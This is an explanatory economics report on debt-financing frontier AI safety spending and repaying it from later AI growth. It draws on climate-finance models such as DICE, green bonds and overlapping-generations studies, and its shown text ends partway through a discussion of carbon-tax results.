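# Borrowing for AI safety now and repaying from later AI growth

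## What would it mean to borrow for AI safety and repay from later growth?

Under debt-financed AI safety, a government would borrow now to make the most advanced AI systems less dangerous, and repay later with taxes on an economy that AI has made larger. The idea comes from climate economics. Abatement, which means cutting emissions, costs money straight away, while most of the benefit goes to people decades later, so some economists asked whether those people could pay for what they gain through debt. Fries and Quante (2023), in *Intergenerational Equitable Climate Change Mitigation*, tried this in DICE, William Nordhaus's model of the world economy and climate, which weighs the cost of abatement against later climate damage. In their version of the model, borrowing to pay for abatement spread the burden more evenly over time and raised the optimal amount of abatement. This report calls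 that finding the financing result.

AI safety looks superficially similar, since the cost comes early and, if things go well, the economy that follows is much richer. Very few people have written about whether it is similar enough for the same financing to work, and the question remains open.

### One government, one loan

Suppose a national government decides to fund frontier safety measures, meaning spending, computing power or delay that makes the most advanced AI systems less likely to cause serious harm. The Foundation for American Innovation's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* gives some idea of what a big public programme might include, such as government-owned data centres cut off from outside networks, and a forum where the heads of the leading AI companies confidentially disclose their plans and develop shared safety protocols.

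The reason to involve a government is that AI developers would not bear most of the harm they risk. Economists call this an externality, which is a cost or benefit that falls on people who had no part in the decision. *A World Climate Bank* (Broome and Foley, 2016) gives the example of someone who burns fuel and considers its price but not the damage to everyone else. Lower catastrophe risk is also a public good, meaning that protecting one person leaves no less protection for others, and that people are protected whether or not they pay, so everyone has a reason to let somebody else pay.

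Spending on AI safety and alignment research has been tiny. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, put it at close to zero percent of GDP, though they relied partly on a figure of about $50 million for 2020. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) estimates that frontier labs spend hundreds of millions of dollars a year on safety research and compliance, which is still only a few thousandths of one percent of a $30 trillion economy.

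To raise the money, the government sells bonds. A bond is a loan that investors can trade. The buyer hands over money today, and the government promises set payments later, which it owes whether or not the safety programme succeeds. The World Bank's green bonds already work this way. The money goes to climate projects, but the Bank owes investors the same repayment however the projects turn out, according to its *IBRD Funding Program*.

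The buyers need a repayment base, which is later income that they can count on the government to tax or claim. For ordinary government debt, that means future budget surpluses before interest. According to *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, people who hold US government bonds are already betting on AI, whether they know it or not, because faster productivity growth would enlarge those surpluses. If that is right, a government may not need a new kind of bond to borrow for AI safety and could pay for it with ordinary debt.

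### A $100 billion illustration

Suppose the government borrows $100 billion for ten years at a real interest rate (the rate after subtracting inflation) of 4%. It pays nothing until the end, when it owes $100 billion × 1.04^10, or about $148 billion. Discounting reverses this calculation. At 4%, a payment of $148 billion ten years from now is worth about $100 billion today.

Now put the loan in a $30 trillion economy, where it starts out at 0.33% of GDP. The share of GDP that the government needs to repay it depends on the interest rate r and the growth rate g:

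repayment share = (100 / 30,000) × ((1 + r) / (1 + g))^10

| Growth per year | GDP after ten years | Repayment as a share of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | $36.6 trillion | 0.40% |
| 4% | $44.4 trillion | 0.33% |
| 10% | $77.8 trillion | 0.19% |

Repaying the debt later takes a smaller share of income than taxing everyone at the start only if the growth rate exceeds the interest rate. With 10% growth, later taxpayers give up a little over half the share that the upfront tax would have taken. With 2% growth, they give up a larger share than the upfront tax would have taken.

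The table's assumption of a 4% interest rate in every row needs testing. Economists often start from the Ramsey rate, the interest rate at which a person is indifferent between spending a little more now and saving it for later. It is roughly ρ + ηg, where ρ is impatience, g is the growth rate and η is how quickly extra consumption loses value. Higher expected growth should therefore raise interest rates, so borrowing at 4% may not be possible in the 10% growth row.

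The loan also does not cause the growth in the table. The 0.19% is small because the economy grew, and in the illustration it would be just as small if the government had spent the $100 billion on motorways.

### Worth it, by debt, and at whose expense?

The proposal combines three separate questions: whether the safety spending is worth its cost, whether debt is the right way to pay for it, and who should repay the debt.

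Jones (2025), in *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.’s existential risk?*, estimates the share of GDP worth spending by multiplying three numbers: how strongly the risk responds to spending (1% more spending cuts it by at least 0.01%), the size of the risk (1%), and the value of an average American's remaining life (180 times a year's consumption). The product is 0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%, which he treats as a likely minimum. His full model gives 15.8% of GDP under its main assumptions, and 8.3% if the risk is half as large.

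The least certain input is how effectively spending reduces risk, about which very little is known. Jones's main case assumes that spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the risk that money can remove, and his simulations vary that fraction from zero to 99%. Where the risk is low and spending does little to reduce it, the optimal amount in his model is zero. Still, in most of his scenarios it is worth spending at least 1% of GDP a year, even with no weight on future generations. In a $30 trillion economy, that is $300 billion a year, three times the total loan in the illustration.

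None of this is an argument for borrowing, though, because people in Jones's model pay for safety out of the same period's income. Safety spending and consumption must add up to what the economy produces in that period. A government that accepted Jones's argument could raise taxes to pay for safety instead of borrowing.

The case for debt has to rest on something else, because a loan changes whose taxes go up and when, but doesn't create more engineers or chips in the year of the spending. Those have to be taken from other uses, and if the borrowing draws away savings and raises interest rates, other investment falls, which economists call crowding out. If the taxpayers of the boom years are the same people as today's taxpayers, the loan only changes when they pay. Economists track who gains and who loses with overlapping-generations models, which divide people into cohorts (people born in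 the same period) that have separate interests and whose lives overlap. The modeller can then assign gains and losses to each cohort.

The payer, who bears the cost of a safety measure, and the beneficiary, who receives the later gain, can be different people, companies or countries. A developer might slow down for safety and lose its customers to a rival, or a state might pay for research that makes everybody's AI safer and then watch the new industries settle abroad. Broome and Foley want their climate bonds to bring about a Pareto improvement, a change that leaves at least one party better off and nobody worse off. A loan for AI safety could do the same only if the people who repaid it had gained more than they paid.

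### A catastrophe avoided and extra output

"Later gain" here can mean either avoiding a catastrophe or the extra output of an economy with powerful AI.

Avoiding catastrophe can be enormously valuable without producing any income. Jones starts from the figure of about $10 million that US policymakers use for the value of a life. Removing a 1% chance of death is then worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per head. But this is the amount people would be willing to pay. It isn't part of anyone's wages or profits, so the government can't tax it. Safety does help the lender by protecting the tax base, which raises expected revenue, though the size of that increase will never appear in a budget.

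A government can tax the extra output from AI growth, but most of that output would come from AI capability, and safety measures may contribute little to it or even hold it back for a while.

Growiec and Prettner estimate what one-off risk of extinction would be worth accepting for transformative AI that lifts economic growth to 30% a year, far above anything in the illustration. With moderate risk aversion and a 3% discount rate, they put it at less than 0.28%. This figure depends heavily on those inputs, but if it is roughly right, most of the value of AI safety comes from lowering the risk of extinction. That gain can't be taxed, so the loan has to be repaid from the extra growth.

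The hazard, written h, is the chance per unit of time that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. Safety measures are meant to lower it. The hazard also matters to lenders, because a severe enough catastrophe would leave nobody to repay them.

### "AI safety debt" and catastrophe bonds

Borrowing money for AI safety is different from "AI safety debt", a term that *Position: We Must Proactively Address AI Safety Debt* (2026) uses for the cost of closing the gaps between the safety approach an AI system has and the one it needs. The phrase adapts "technical debt", the programmers' term for shortcuts that somebody will have to fix later. AI safety debt grows when developers skip safety work, so a government that borrowed money to fund that work might well reduce it.

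AI catastrophe bonds are a form of insurance. Under the scheme that AI Frontiers published, investors put up money that is held in safe assets, and an AI developer pays them a yearly fee of perhaps 10–14% of the total. If a specified kind of disaster occurs, the investors lose their money and it goes to cover the damage. Developers with poor safety practices would pay a higher fee, so the scheme could also help prevent disasters. But the investors' money would be spent after the harm, and the bonds are expected to raise only up to about $500 million at first, across five labs.

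### The forum question, and what came after it

In an Effective Altruism Forum thread called *Is there anything like “green bonds” for x-risk mitigation?* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk), a reader of Broome and Foley described their World Climate Bank, which would issue debt for later generations to repay, as "an intergenerational win-win". The reader asked whether anything similar could work for other projects that matter to longtermists, people who give great weight to the far future. The question set aside possible credit risk, which is a good part of the difficulty for AI.

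The thread's only reply called the idea very interesting and quoted Broome and Foley, who suggest the bank could stay solvent through a claim on carbon tax revenue or a share of national budgets, with some penalty for countries that withdraw. Nobody in the thread said what would replace the carbon tax for AI. One candidate is a tax on AI chips, which Jones raises at the end of his paper as a way to fund safety research.

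As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a formal model of debt-financed AI safety. Several models come near it.

In *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, Cook and Corlouer (2022) asked how fast philanthropists should spend the money they have set aside for AGI safety. In their model, the funder's capital M earns interest at rate r and is spent on research (x_R) and on influence over AI developers (x_I), so it changes at the rate rM − x_R − x_I. The best schedules spent between 5% and 35% of the capital each year, compared with at most 3% in practice at the time. The highest rate was for the case where AI arrives soon and safety is hard. A funder in that case might well want to borrow, but the model can't be used to test this because it requires M to stay at or above zero.

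Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argue that real interest rates would be much higher if markets expected transformative AI soon. They suggest that anyone who thinks the markets are wrong could borrow cheaply now and spend the money on AI safety. This is a bet for a private person or foundation with unusual beliefs, and it doesn't involve taxpayers. Cheap loans are available only while most lenders disagree with the borrower.

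*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) presents the closest model so far. A lab divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and customers, and a regulator decides whether extra computing power for safety comes from capability research or customers. Taking it from customers leaves the arrival dates of AI capabilities unchanged, while taking it from capability research delays the frontier and everything a finished frontier would provide. In the main scenario, Gan assumes a 75% probability of catastrophe at full speed. Taking computing power from customers, and putting more of it into safety early on, cuts that probability to 51%, and customers lose about two months' worth of services.

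Like the taxpayers in the loan story, the customers in Gan's model give something up first and get a safer and more capable AI afterwards. But the three shares of computing power have to add up to one at every moment, so the lab can't use next year's chips this year. There is also no lender between the people who give something up and those who benefit later.

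## What did the climate models find about financing?

Two research teams have added borrowing to DICE, a model of the climate and the economy. Fries and Quante used loans that spread the cost of abatement over 60 years. Orlov, Rovenskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Green bonds, transition to a low-carbon economy, and intertemporal welfare allocation*, used bonds repaid by a later tax. In both studies, borrowing made faster emission cuts optimal. Both also assumed an interest rate well below the return on capital in the model, which seems to account for much of the financing result.

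### What DICE balances

DICE has an imaginary decision-maker, called the social planner, who chooses how much of the world's output to save and what share of emissions to cut at each time step over several centuries. The best plan is the one with the highest total welfare, the sum of the utility people get from consumption at every date. Later utility counts for less because the planner discounts it at ρ, the rate of time preference.

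Suppose the planner considers cutting emissions slightly more in one particular year. The cost falls in that year, and climate damage is slightly lower in all the years that follow. To compare these amounts, the planner gives each dollar two weights. The first is the discount factor, which shrinks by ρ a year. The second is marginal utility, the extra welfare from one more dollar, which shrinks as people get richer. On the best path, the two sides balance:

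weighted cost of slightly more abatement = weighted damage that it prevents

This condition applies to the last dollar spent and barely limits how the total burden is divided between generations. Suppose that people alive now spend 1% of their income on abatement, and that a later generation loses 5% of its income to climate damage. The planner will keep abatement at 1% if one more dollar of it would prevent only one weighted dollar of damage. The gap between 1% and 5% affects the decision only through its small effect on marginal utility.

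Fries and Quante also measured the delay between paying for abatement and benefiting from it. For abatement in a given year, they calculated what share of the weighted benefit arrives in each later year. On the best path these shares add up to one, so they can be used as weights to calculate an average delay. In the 2016 version of DICE, the average is about 70 years, so someone who pays for abatement in 2030 is on average paying for damage avoided around 2100.

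The paper measures burden as cost per GDP, which is a year's abatement costs plus climate damage, divided by that year's GDP. It uses a ratio because a richer generation can pay more. It also averages the ratio over the expected lifetimes of people born in each year to compare cohorts. On the ordinary DICE path, later generations bear a higher cost relative to GDP, even though they are much richer.

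Uncertainty about interest rates made this worse. Fries and Quante let ρ vary at random over time in 10,000 simulated paths. The randomness made no difference while the abatement plan stayed fixed, because an uncertain rate has the same effect on the plan as a suitably chosen certain one. But when the planner could adjust abatement to the current rate, they cut emissions more slowly whenever the rate was high. Expected emissions rose, and so did expected costs in later years.

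### Sixty loans for each year's abatement

In the simplest version of their financing scheme, the planner borrows the whole cost of a year's abatement and repays it in one go, ΔT years later (formula 11 in the paper):

C_A(t + ΔT) = C_μ(t) × (1 + FR × ΔT)

C_μ(t) is the cost of the abatement carried out in year t, and C_A is what people pay, counted in the year they pay it. FR is the forward rate, the interest rate that borrower and lender fix in year t for the whole length of the loan. By the usual convention for forward rates, the total is the same as with compound interest, although the formula looks like simple interest. With ΔT = 0 there is no loan, and the model reduces to ordinary DICE.

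For their experiments, Fries and Quante split each year's cost into 60 equal loans. The first falls due after one year and the last after 60. What people pay in year T_j is therefore the sum of the instalments due from the 60 years before it (formula 12):

C_A(T_j) = Σ_i (1/60) × C_μ(T_i) × (1 + FR(T_i, T_j) × (T_j − T_i))

For example, if abatement costs $60 this year and the interest rate is 1.5%, the planner takes out sixty $1 loans, with one due each year for the next sixty years. People repay $1.02 next year, $1.56 in year 30 and $2.44 in year 60, for a total of about $98 over the sixty years. Each later year's abatement adds another sixty loans, so after sixty years people are paying instalments on sixty years' worth of abatement at once.

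In Fries and Quante's model runs, pushing costs into the future helped the people living then, though the two acknowledge that this might seem unfair. A planner who could pay later chose to cut emissions faster, which left less damage. Costs fell in the very far future without rising substantially in the near future. When interest rates were uncertain, financing also significantly reduced the risk of very high costs.

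The improvement was uneven, though. Generations in the near future still carried a high burden, presumably because they repay the loans while also living with damage from emissions that nobody prevented. The people alive at the start had the lowest costs in every version of the model.

The paper's abstract also mentions a path that limits the cost to each generation to 3% of GDP. It would be easy to take this for a result of borrowing, but it comes from a separate extension that has no loans for abatement in it. In that extension, Fries and Quante multiply climate damage by an extra factor once it reaches 3% of GDP. The reasoning is that very large bills are harder to finance, so lenders would demand a premium. The factor makes large damage so expensive that the planner cuts emissions fast enough to avoid it. (The paper gives the value of the factor as 10%, which would shrink the damage if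 taken literally. The surrounding text makes clear that it should be greater than one.)

When interest rates were certain, the penalty on large damage kept the burden within 3% for every generation. When rates were uncertain, the average burden sometimes exceeded that limit, because low-cost scenarios didn't fully offset high-cost ones. The 3% limit is an illustrative benchmark, chosen partly because it resembles other proposals for a fair share of national income. A companion paper, *Implied CO2-Price, Carbon Interest Rate, Fair Share of GDP* (Fries, 2023), adds a climate transformation fund to the model, and Fries and Quante report that such a fund could run on less than 3% of GDP. But the penalty did more for equality between generations than the loans, and a government can't reproduce the penalty's effect by issuing debt.

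### Bonds and a green tax

Orlov and colleagues used the 2013 version of DICE, which moves in steps of five years. In their version, bonds pay for all abatement, and a "green tax" on the world's output repays them. The debt B changes from one step to the next like this:

B(t + 1) = (1 + r_B)^5 × B(t) + 5 × (Λ(t) − τ(t)) × Ω(t)Y(t)

The first term is the old debt plus five years of interest at the bond rate r_B. In the second, Ω(t)Y(t) is yearly output after climate damage, Λ is the share of that output spent on abatement, and τ is the share taken by the green tax. If the tax doesn't cover the cost of abatement, the debt grows. For example, a debt of $20 trillion at a 3% bond rate grows to $23.2 trillion in five years. If output is $100 trillion a year, abatement takes 1% of it and there is no tax, new borrowing adds $5 trillion over the same period, bringing the total to $28.2 trillion.

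The debt must be zero at the start and end of the model, so the planner cannot repay old bonds with new ones forever. The money comes from lenders outside the modelled economy, which is a strange assumption for a model of the whole world. Orlov and colleagues call this assumption critical.

At a bond rate of 3%, the planner's best plan has three phases. From 2010 to 2115, there is no green tax, and bonds pay for abatement, whose cost rises to 1.2% of GDP. From 2120 to 2200, the tax rises as high as 5% of GDP and repays the debt. From 2205 onwards, the tax pays for abatement and the planner issues no more bonds. The optimisation produced these phases; Orlov and colleagues didn't impose them. An earlier model by Flaherty and colleagues (2016) had a similar tax rate of about 5% at the same interest rate, but with the length of each phase fixed in advance. The agreement is weak support because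 Flaherty's team chose the tax rate by hand.

Orlov and colleagues assessed who gained by comparing several scenarios with one in which nobody cuts emissions. They judged Pareto improvements date by date because the model has a single household that lives through the whole period, not separate cohorts.

| Scenario | Period of welfare loss, compared with no mitigation | Peak carbon in the atmosphere, compared with optimal mitigation without bonds |
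|---|---|---|
| Optimal mitigation, no bonds | 75 years, until 2085 | – |
| Consumption floor, no bonds | None | Higher |
| Bonds at 3% | 45 years, until 2055 | About 20% lower |
| Bonds at 2.2% with a consumption floor | None | About 33% lower |

Bonds at 3% therefore cut 30 years from the period in which people are worse off than they would be without any climate policy. But people living between 2120 and 2200 consume less than they would under optimal mitigation without bonds, because they are paying off the debt.

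Some people lose in the first few decades, even though nobody is paying the green tax then, because the planner holds down their consumption to invest more. The planner does this because capital in the model earns about 5% at the start, while the bonds cost 3%, and a larger economy can carry more debt later. This raises total welfare over the centuries, which is the planner's only goal. For the same reason, bonds alone didn't produce a Pareto improvement at any interest rate that Orlov and colleagues tested, even zero.

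To get one, Orlov and colleagues had to add a rule that consumption may never fall below a floor. In the scenario with bonds, the floor at each date is the higher of consumption without any mitigation and consumption under optimal mitigation without bonds. The planner can meet it and still repay the debt only if the bond rate is 2.2% or lower. Orlov and colleagues attribute the 33% reduction in the table to the lower interest rate, which allows the planner to issue more bonds. The floor itself doesn't explain the reduction, because without bonds they could set the floor only at the no-mitigation level, and the planner met it by cutting emissions less, which pushed peak carbon up.

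How strict the floor is also matters. *Green bonds, transition to a low-carbon economy, and intergenerational fairness* (Orlov, Rovenskaya and colleagues, 2018), an earlier version of the study, set the floor at the no-mitigation level even in the scenario with bonds, and found that a bond rate of 3% was low enough.

Without any floor, the model has no optimal solution at bond rates above 5.1%, roughly the initial return on capital. Orlov and colleagues explain that bonds are too expensive to use above that rate. Abatement could still be affordable, because a green tax that matched its cost in every period would require no debt. The model would then be the same as ordinary DICE.

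Some of these results depend on the climate assumptions. Orlov and colleagues tried three formulas for climate damage in their 2018 version, including a much harsher one. The three phases appeared each time, with more abatement and higher taxes where damage was worse. This is reassuring because estimates of damage have risen. *Policies, projections, and the social cost of carbon* (Barrage and Nordhaus, 2024), which presents the newest version of DICE, puts the cost of one more ton of CO2 in 2020 at $66 under current policies, compared with $37 in the 2016 version, though the earlier figure is in older dollars. The model's eventual return to pre-industrial carbon levels is less well supported, since it relies on technology that removes more carbon than people emit from 2155 onwards.

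### When a loan raises welfare

A planner in DICE gains from borrowing whenever the interest rate on the loan is below the Ramsey rate, ρ + ηg. This condition and its implications for the two studies are inferences from their equations, and the researchers might not agree with all of them.

The planner weights a future payment by a discount factor and by the marginal utility of consumption. With each year of delay, the discount factor falls at rate ρ. Marginal utility falls at rate ηg, because consumption grows at rate g and each 1% rise in consumption lowers the value of an extra dollar by η%. The sum, ρ + ηg, is the Ramsey rate, which Fries and Quante also derive in an appendix.

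Meanwhile, the loan grows at its own interest rate, r. If the planner borrows $1 and repays it after T years, the repayment costs this much in today's welfare terms:

present welfare cost = ((1 + r) / (1 + ρ + ηg))^T

If r is lower than ρ + ηg, borrowing raises welfare because the planner values the later repayment at less than a dollar paid now. If the two are equal, the planner gains nothing by waiting. If r is higher, paying now is better.

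The version of DICE that Orlov and colleagues used has ρ = 1.5% and η = 1.45. *Revisiting the social cost of carbon* (Nordhaus, 2017) reports that the 2016 version treats discounting the same way and has output per head growing 2.1% a year until 2050 and 1.9% a year until 2100. With g = 2%, the Ramsey rate is 1.5% + 1.45 × 2% = 4.4%. The table shows what a borrowed dollar costs the planner at this discount rate.

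| Interest rate on the loan | Present welfare cost of $1 repaid after 30 years | After 60 years | Where the rate comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | $0.43 | $0.18 | Time preference in DICE |
| 2.2% | $0.53 | $0.28 | Highest rate at which Orlov and colleagues could meet the floor |
| 3% | $0.67 | $0.44 | Their main scenario with bonds |
| 4.4% | $1.00 | $1.00 | Ramsey rate |
| 5.1% | $1.22 | $1.49 | Highest rate with a solution in their model |

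In the last row, the planner apparently still uses bonds at rates above 4.4%. This can be consistent with the condition because the Ramsey rate rises with growth, and growth in DICE is fastest at the beginning. A Ramsey rate of 5.1% corresponds to growth of about 2.5% a year, which is plausible for the model's first decades.

The condition is not specific to climate change. A planner who can borrow at 3% while capital earns 5% should borrow for almost any purpose, including AI safety, or simply to invest. Over 30 years at those rates, a borrowed dollar would grow to $4.32 if invested and the debt would grow to $2.43, leaving a profit of $1.89 without any abatement.

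*Implied CO2-Price and Interest Rate of Carbon* (2023) reaches a similar rule. It derives an interest rate of carbon from the model and concludes that abatement should be financed with loans if anyone will lend below that rate. In ordinary DICE, the interest rate of carbon is much higher than the discount rate. The paper attributes this to the planner balancing changes in discounted utility rather than costs in dollars, which is also why the Ramsey rate is higher than ρ.

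### How much of the result is cheap credit?

Fries and Quante's answer depends on the interest rate on their loans, which they write "corresponds to the current discount rate". Economists use "discount rate" for two different things, which Nordhaus distinguishes. The welfare discount rate, ρ, applies to the well-being of different generations, and nobody can observe it in a market. The goods discount rate is the return on capital, which averages about 4¼% a year up to 2100 in the 2016 model.

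According to the paper's methods section, loans accrue interest at ρ, the rate of time preference. The forward rate FR comes from the paper's interest-rate model, which describes ρ, and the paper discounts relative to a bank account that also grows at ρ. Without randomness, a loan grows at a constant ρ, or 1.5% a year with the standard DICE value. This rate leaves out the ηg term of the Ramsey rate, so the planner can borrow at almost three percentage points less than capital earns in the same model.

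Fries and Quante say that for a fixed emission path, their loans leave the present value of abatement costs unchanged, and that the effect on fairness comes from changes in timing, "not value creation". That is correct if the payments are discounted at ρ. But the planner in DICE applies ρ to utility and discounts dollars at the full Ramsey rate, which makes a loan at 1.5% cheap. A dollar repaid after 30 years costs 43 cents in present value. Averaged over all sixty loans in their scheme, a dollar of abatement costs about 48 cents, so it isn't surprising that the planner buys more of it.

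If the loans charged 4.4% interest instead, a dollar of abatement would still cost a dollar in present value, no matter when the loan was repaid. The balance between abatement and damage would be the same as without loans, so the planner would have no reason to cut emissions faster.

The gain in fairness would probably disappear too. On the ordinary DICE path, later generations carry the heavier burden, so a loan that only moves costs to later dates makes the imbalance worse. Fries and Quante attribute the improvement in their runs to the extra abatement that financing encourages, and that abatement seems to come from the low interest rate.

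Incomes would also no longer grow as fast as the debt. After 30 years of 2% income growth, repaying a dollar borrowed at 1.5% interest takes a smaller share of income than paying at once would have. At 4.4%, it takes about twice the share that paying at once would have.

Orlov and colleagues treat the bond rate as an assumption and vary it, which makes the role of cheap credit much easier to see. In their 2018 version, a bond rate of 2.5% led the planner to run up a debt of 400% of GDP and take 300 years to repay it, with a green tax that reached 10.6% of GDP. At 4.5%, the debt never exceeded 3% of GDP and was repaid after 35 years. The two-point increase turned borrowing from the main way of paying for climate policy into a minor one. The shorter period of losses and the 20% cut in peak carbon assume a rate of 3%, and both benefits would shrink as the rate rose.

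A low interest rate can still be realistic. Orlov and colleagues took their 3% from long-term green bonds that organisations had sold. Rates on such bonds usually aren't adjusted for inflation, but DICE works in inflation-adjusted money, so the comparable real rate may have been even lower. Safe borrowers often pay less than the average return on capital, but part of that gap is a reward for risk, and the basic version of DICE has no risk in it. A modeller therefore can't use it to tell whether a government that borrows at 3% is getting a bargain or paying the normal price for a safe loan.

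The calculations above also apply only to small loans. A debt of several times GDP would change how fast consumption grows, and therefore the Ramsey rate. Someone would have to rerun the model to find out how much of the financing result holds at a higher interest rate. Fries and Quante published their code, which makes this fairly easy. The code has a setting for how far the interest rate on loans exceeds the discount rate, and they left it at zero. Setting it to ηg, about 2.9 percentage points with the numbers used here, would test whether financing still speeds up abatement when credit is no longer cheap.

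## Can people now really borrow from people later?

When a government sells bonds to its own citizens, people alive today buy them, and the government spends the money on workers and machines that exist today. When the debt falls due, the taxpayers of that time pay the bondholders of that time, so no resources move from the future to the present. This is the closed-economy objection to the financing result. Even Broome and Foley, who want to pay for climate policy with debt, say that such borrowing is "not literally borrowing from the future".

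A single country can borrow from its later citizens by borrowing abroad, as Corvino (2024) explains in *Carbon Pricing and Intergenerational Fairness*. If German savers buy Brazilian bonds, Brazil can use more resources this year than it produces, and later Brazilians will repay the Germans' heirs. But countries can't all do this at once, because the world as a whole has nobody else to borrow from. This is a problem for climate policy, which only works if most of the world takes part.

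### Lenders from outside the world

Orlov and colleagues assume outside lenders, so households in their model can consume or invest everything the world produces during the decades without a green tax, and abatement is extra. Nobody in the model has to give up the steel and labour that abatement uses.

Orlov and colleagues suggest that central banks could act as the outside lender by creating money to buy green bonds, much as they did with other bonds after the 2008 financial crisis. They also suggest an international agency that would issue the bonds and set the interest rate. I don't think either idea answers the objection.

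If the economy has idle workers and factories, new money can put them to work without anyone having to give anything up. Otherwise, people who build wind farms, for example, have to stop building something else.

Orlov also tried the model without outside lenders and presented the results at a conference in December 2018. According to the abstract on the website of his research institute, IIASA (2018), households in this version divided their savings between bonds and capital. External debt could make the outcome fairer between generations. Internal debt didn't, but it still encouraged abatement and helped to smooth the carbon tax. The 2024 article models only external debt, so its gains in fairness seem to depend on lenders that don't exist in the real world.

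Internal debt fails in a model with a single household because that household owns the bonds and also owes the taxes that will repay them, so the two largely cancel out.

### Leaving later people less

Broome and Foley answer that people today can make later people pay by leaving them less. They explain this with two islands. Smog from Windward Island drifts onto Leeward Island, and the wind is so strong that the Leeward Islanders can't send anything back to pay for cleaner air. But suppose the Windward Islanders have always floated gifts downwind. They can then cut the smog and keep some of the gifts as compensation, and both islands can end up better off.

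People today leave their descendants roads, cities, factories and unused natural resources. Broome and Foley propose shifting some of that investment into cutting emissions, while keeping total consumption today the same. A world government could order this shift, and a market economy can achieve it by selling climate bonds. Investors who buy the bonds have less money for other assets, so interest rates rise and companies cancel projects that are no longer profitable. The bond money funds green investment and compensates people who lose from higher energy prices. Later generations inherit less conventional capital but a better climate.

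Suppose the world produces $100 trillion a year, consumes $75 trillion and invests $25 trillion. Climate bonds move $2 trillion from conventional investment to abatement. Consumption stays at $75 trillion, so people today lose nothing overall. If the cancelled projects would have earned 5% a year, with the proceeds reinvested, people thirty years later are $8.6 trillion poorer. They are better off overall only if the abatement is worth more than that to them by then.

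This calculation doesn't depend on the interest rate on the bonds. At 3%, the debt would grow to only $4.9 trillion, but the world would still have lost investment worth $8.6 trillion. For the world as a whole, the cost of borrowing is the return on whatever it displaces. Much of the financing result depends on cheap credit, which is therefore available to one borrower at most, and only at somebody else's expense.

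The argument so far assumes that people today want to leave something behind. Broome and Foley think most do, since few wealthy people convert everything they own into an income that stops when they die. But they also have an answer for a completely selfish generation, which relies on lives overlapping. The people alive now (A) overlap with their children (B), who overlap with a later generation (C) that A will never meet. B gives resources to A when A is old and collects resources from C when B is old, so A gains, B breaks even and C ends up with less.

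People now can borrow from people later through government debt, if the young buy it. Mainly Macro (2012), an economics blog, describes how a government could sell bonds to the young to pay for climate policy and have future generations repay them. Pensions can do this too. The young pay older people more now and receive more from the next generation when they retire. *The Climate-Pension Deal*, a paper on bargains between generations, also treats debt and pensions as ways for later generations to compensate earlier ones.

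### What could go wrong with the trade

Broome and Foley say that higher interest rates eliminate the projects with the lowest returns, "as efficiency requires". This holds if a project's return to its investors matches its value to everybody else. But many useful projects, such as basic research and flood defences, can be worth a great deal to society while earning very little for their investors. A rise in interest rates could stop these projects before it stopped a profitable casino.

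Corvino reports a worry in the literature that climate bonds would make it harder for governments to borrow for other purposes, at a time when almost every country already relies on debt. If a government cancels a hospital for this reason, the hospital is part of what people give up for the climate bond, even if no investor would have counted it as a project.

Debt might also leave conventional investment unchanged. If parents cared about their descendants' income as much as their own, they could respond to the new debt by saving more, so that their heirs could pay the extra tax. Today's parents would then have paid for the abatement themselves. Economists call this Ricardian equivalence. Few believe it holds fully, but the more people behave this way, the less of the cost reaches later generations.

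Compensating the losers is also difficult. Broome and Foley want to compensate consumers for higher energy prices and pay the owners of fossil fuel reserves to leave the fuel in the ground. Carbon tax revenue would cover part of the cost, and borrowing would cover the rest. The owners would receive only what their reserves are really worth, which Broome and Foley argue is less than the market price, because burning all of them would wreck the economy that is supposed to buy them. An owner who had paid the market price would probably not feel compensated. Neither would the coal miner in Corvino's example, who receives the same income in unemployment benefits but misses the job.

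Philosophers have raised deeper objections. Lawlor (2016), in *The Absurdity of Economists' Sacrifice-free Solutions to Climate Change*, argues that the proposal relies on questionable assumptions and could harm both present and future generations. Kelleher (2015), in *Is There a Sacrifice-Free Solution to Climate Change?*, thinks the economic argument is unsound, mainly because of what the philosopher Derek Parfit called the non-identity effect. A large policy change affects who meets whom and when they have children, so different people will be born. The people who enjoy the better climate would not otherwise have existed, so it is unclear whom it compensates. Kelleher still thinks the same effect points to a more plausible, philosophical route to a solution without sacrifice.

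These objections make it doubtful that nobody at all would lose, but they don't show that shifting costs is impossible. Working out how much of the cost can shift partly requires a model.

### A test with 55 cohorts

*Making Carbon Taxation a Generational Win Win* (Kotlikoff, Kubler and colleagues, 2019) uses an overlapping-generations model that takes most of its assumptions, including those about climate damage, from DICE. The model treats the world as one region. Each cohort works for 40 years and is retired for 15, so 55 cohorts are alive at any time, and "birth" means something like starting work. Everybody is selfish and saves only for their own old age.

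This model has no outside lenders. Everything that households save goes into physical capital, land, fossil fuel companies or government debt, so debt competes directly with capital for the same savings. A government agency pays or taxes each cohort a fixed amount according to its year of birth, and borrows to cover the difference:

D(t + 1) = (1 + r(t)) × D(t) + net payments to cohorts in year t

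D is the debt and r is the interest rate. Orlov and colleagues could choose their bond rate, but in this model the supply of savings and the demand for capital determine r, so more debt raises it.

Kotlikoff and colleagues then looked for the carbon tax that would raise everybody's welfare by the same percentage, relative to having no climate policy. They measured welfare in consumption, so a 1% gain is as good as consuming 1% more in every remaining year of life. They also calculated what the same carbon tax would do if the agency neither paid nor taxed anyone.

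| | Damage as in DICE | Six-fold damage |
|---|---|---|
| Starting carbon tax per ton of CO2 | $30 | $70 |
| Largest loss without transfers | 0.94% | 0.40% |
| Largest gain without transfers | 7.54% | 45.04% |
| Gain for every cohort with transfers | 0.73% | 4.69% |
| Largest payment to a cohort, as a share of lifetime consumption | 1.2% | 10.3% |
| Largest tax on a cohort, as a share of lifetime consumption | 8.1% | 50.1% |
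| Highest reported debt, as a share of GDP | 82% | 134% |
| Long-run interest rate without climate policy | 4.0% | 4.1% |
| Long-run interest rate with carbon tax and transfers | 5.4% | 8.5% |

Without compensating transfers, a carbon tax leaves mostly young people worse off. People already alive when the tax begins lose up to 0.84%, and the loss peaks at 0.94% for those born about five years later. Losses continue for people born up to about 35 years after the start, because they pay more for energy and see little of the benefit. The oldest people gain as much as 4.5%, since they own fossil fuel reserves that rise in value with the price of energy.

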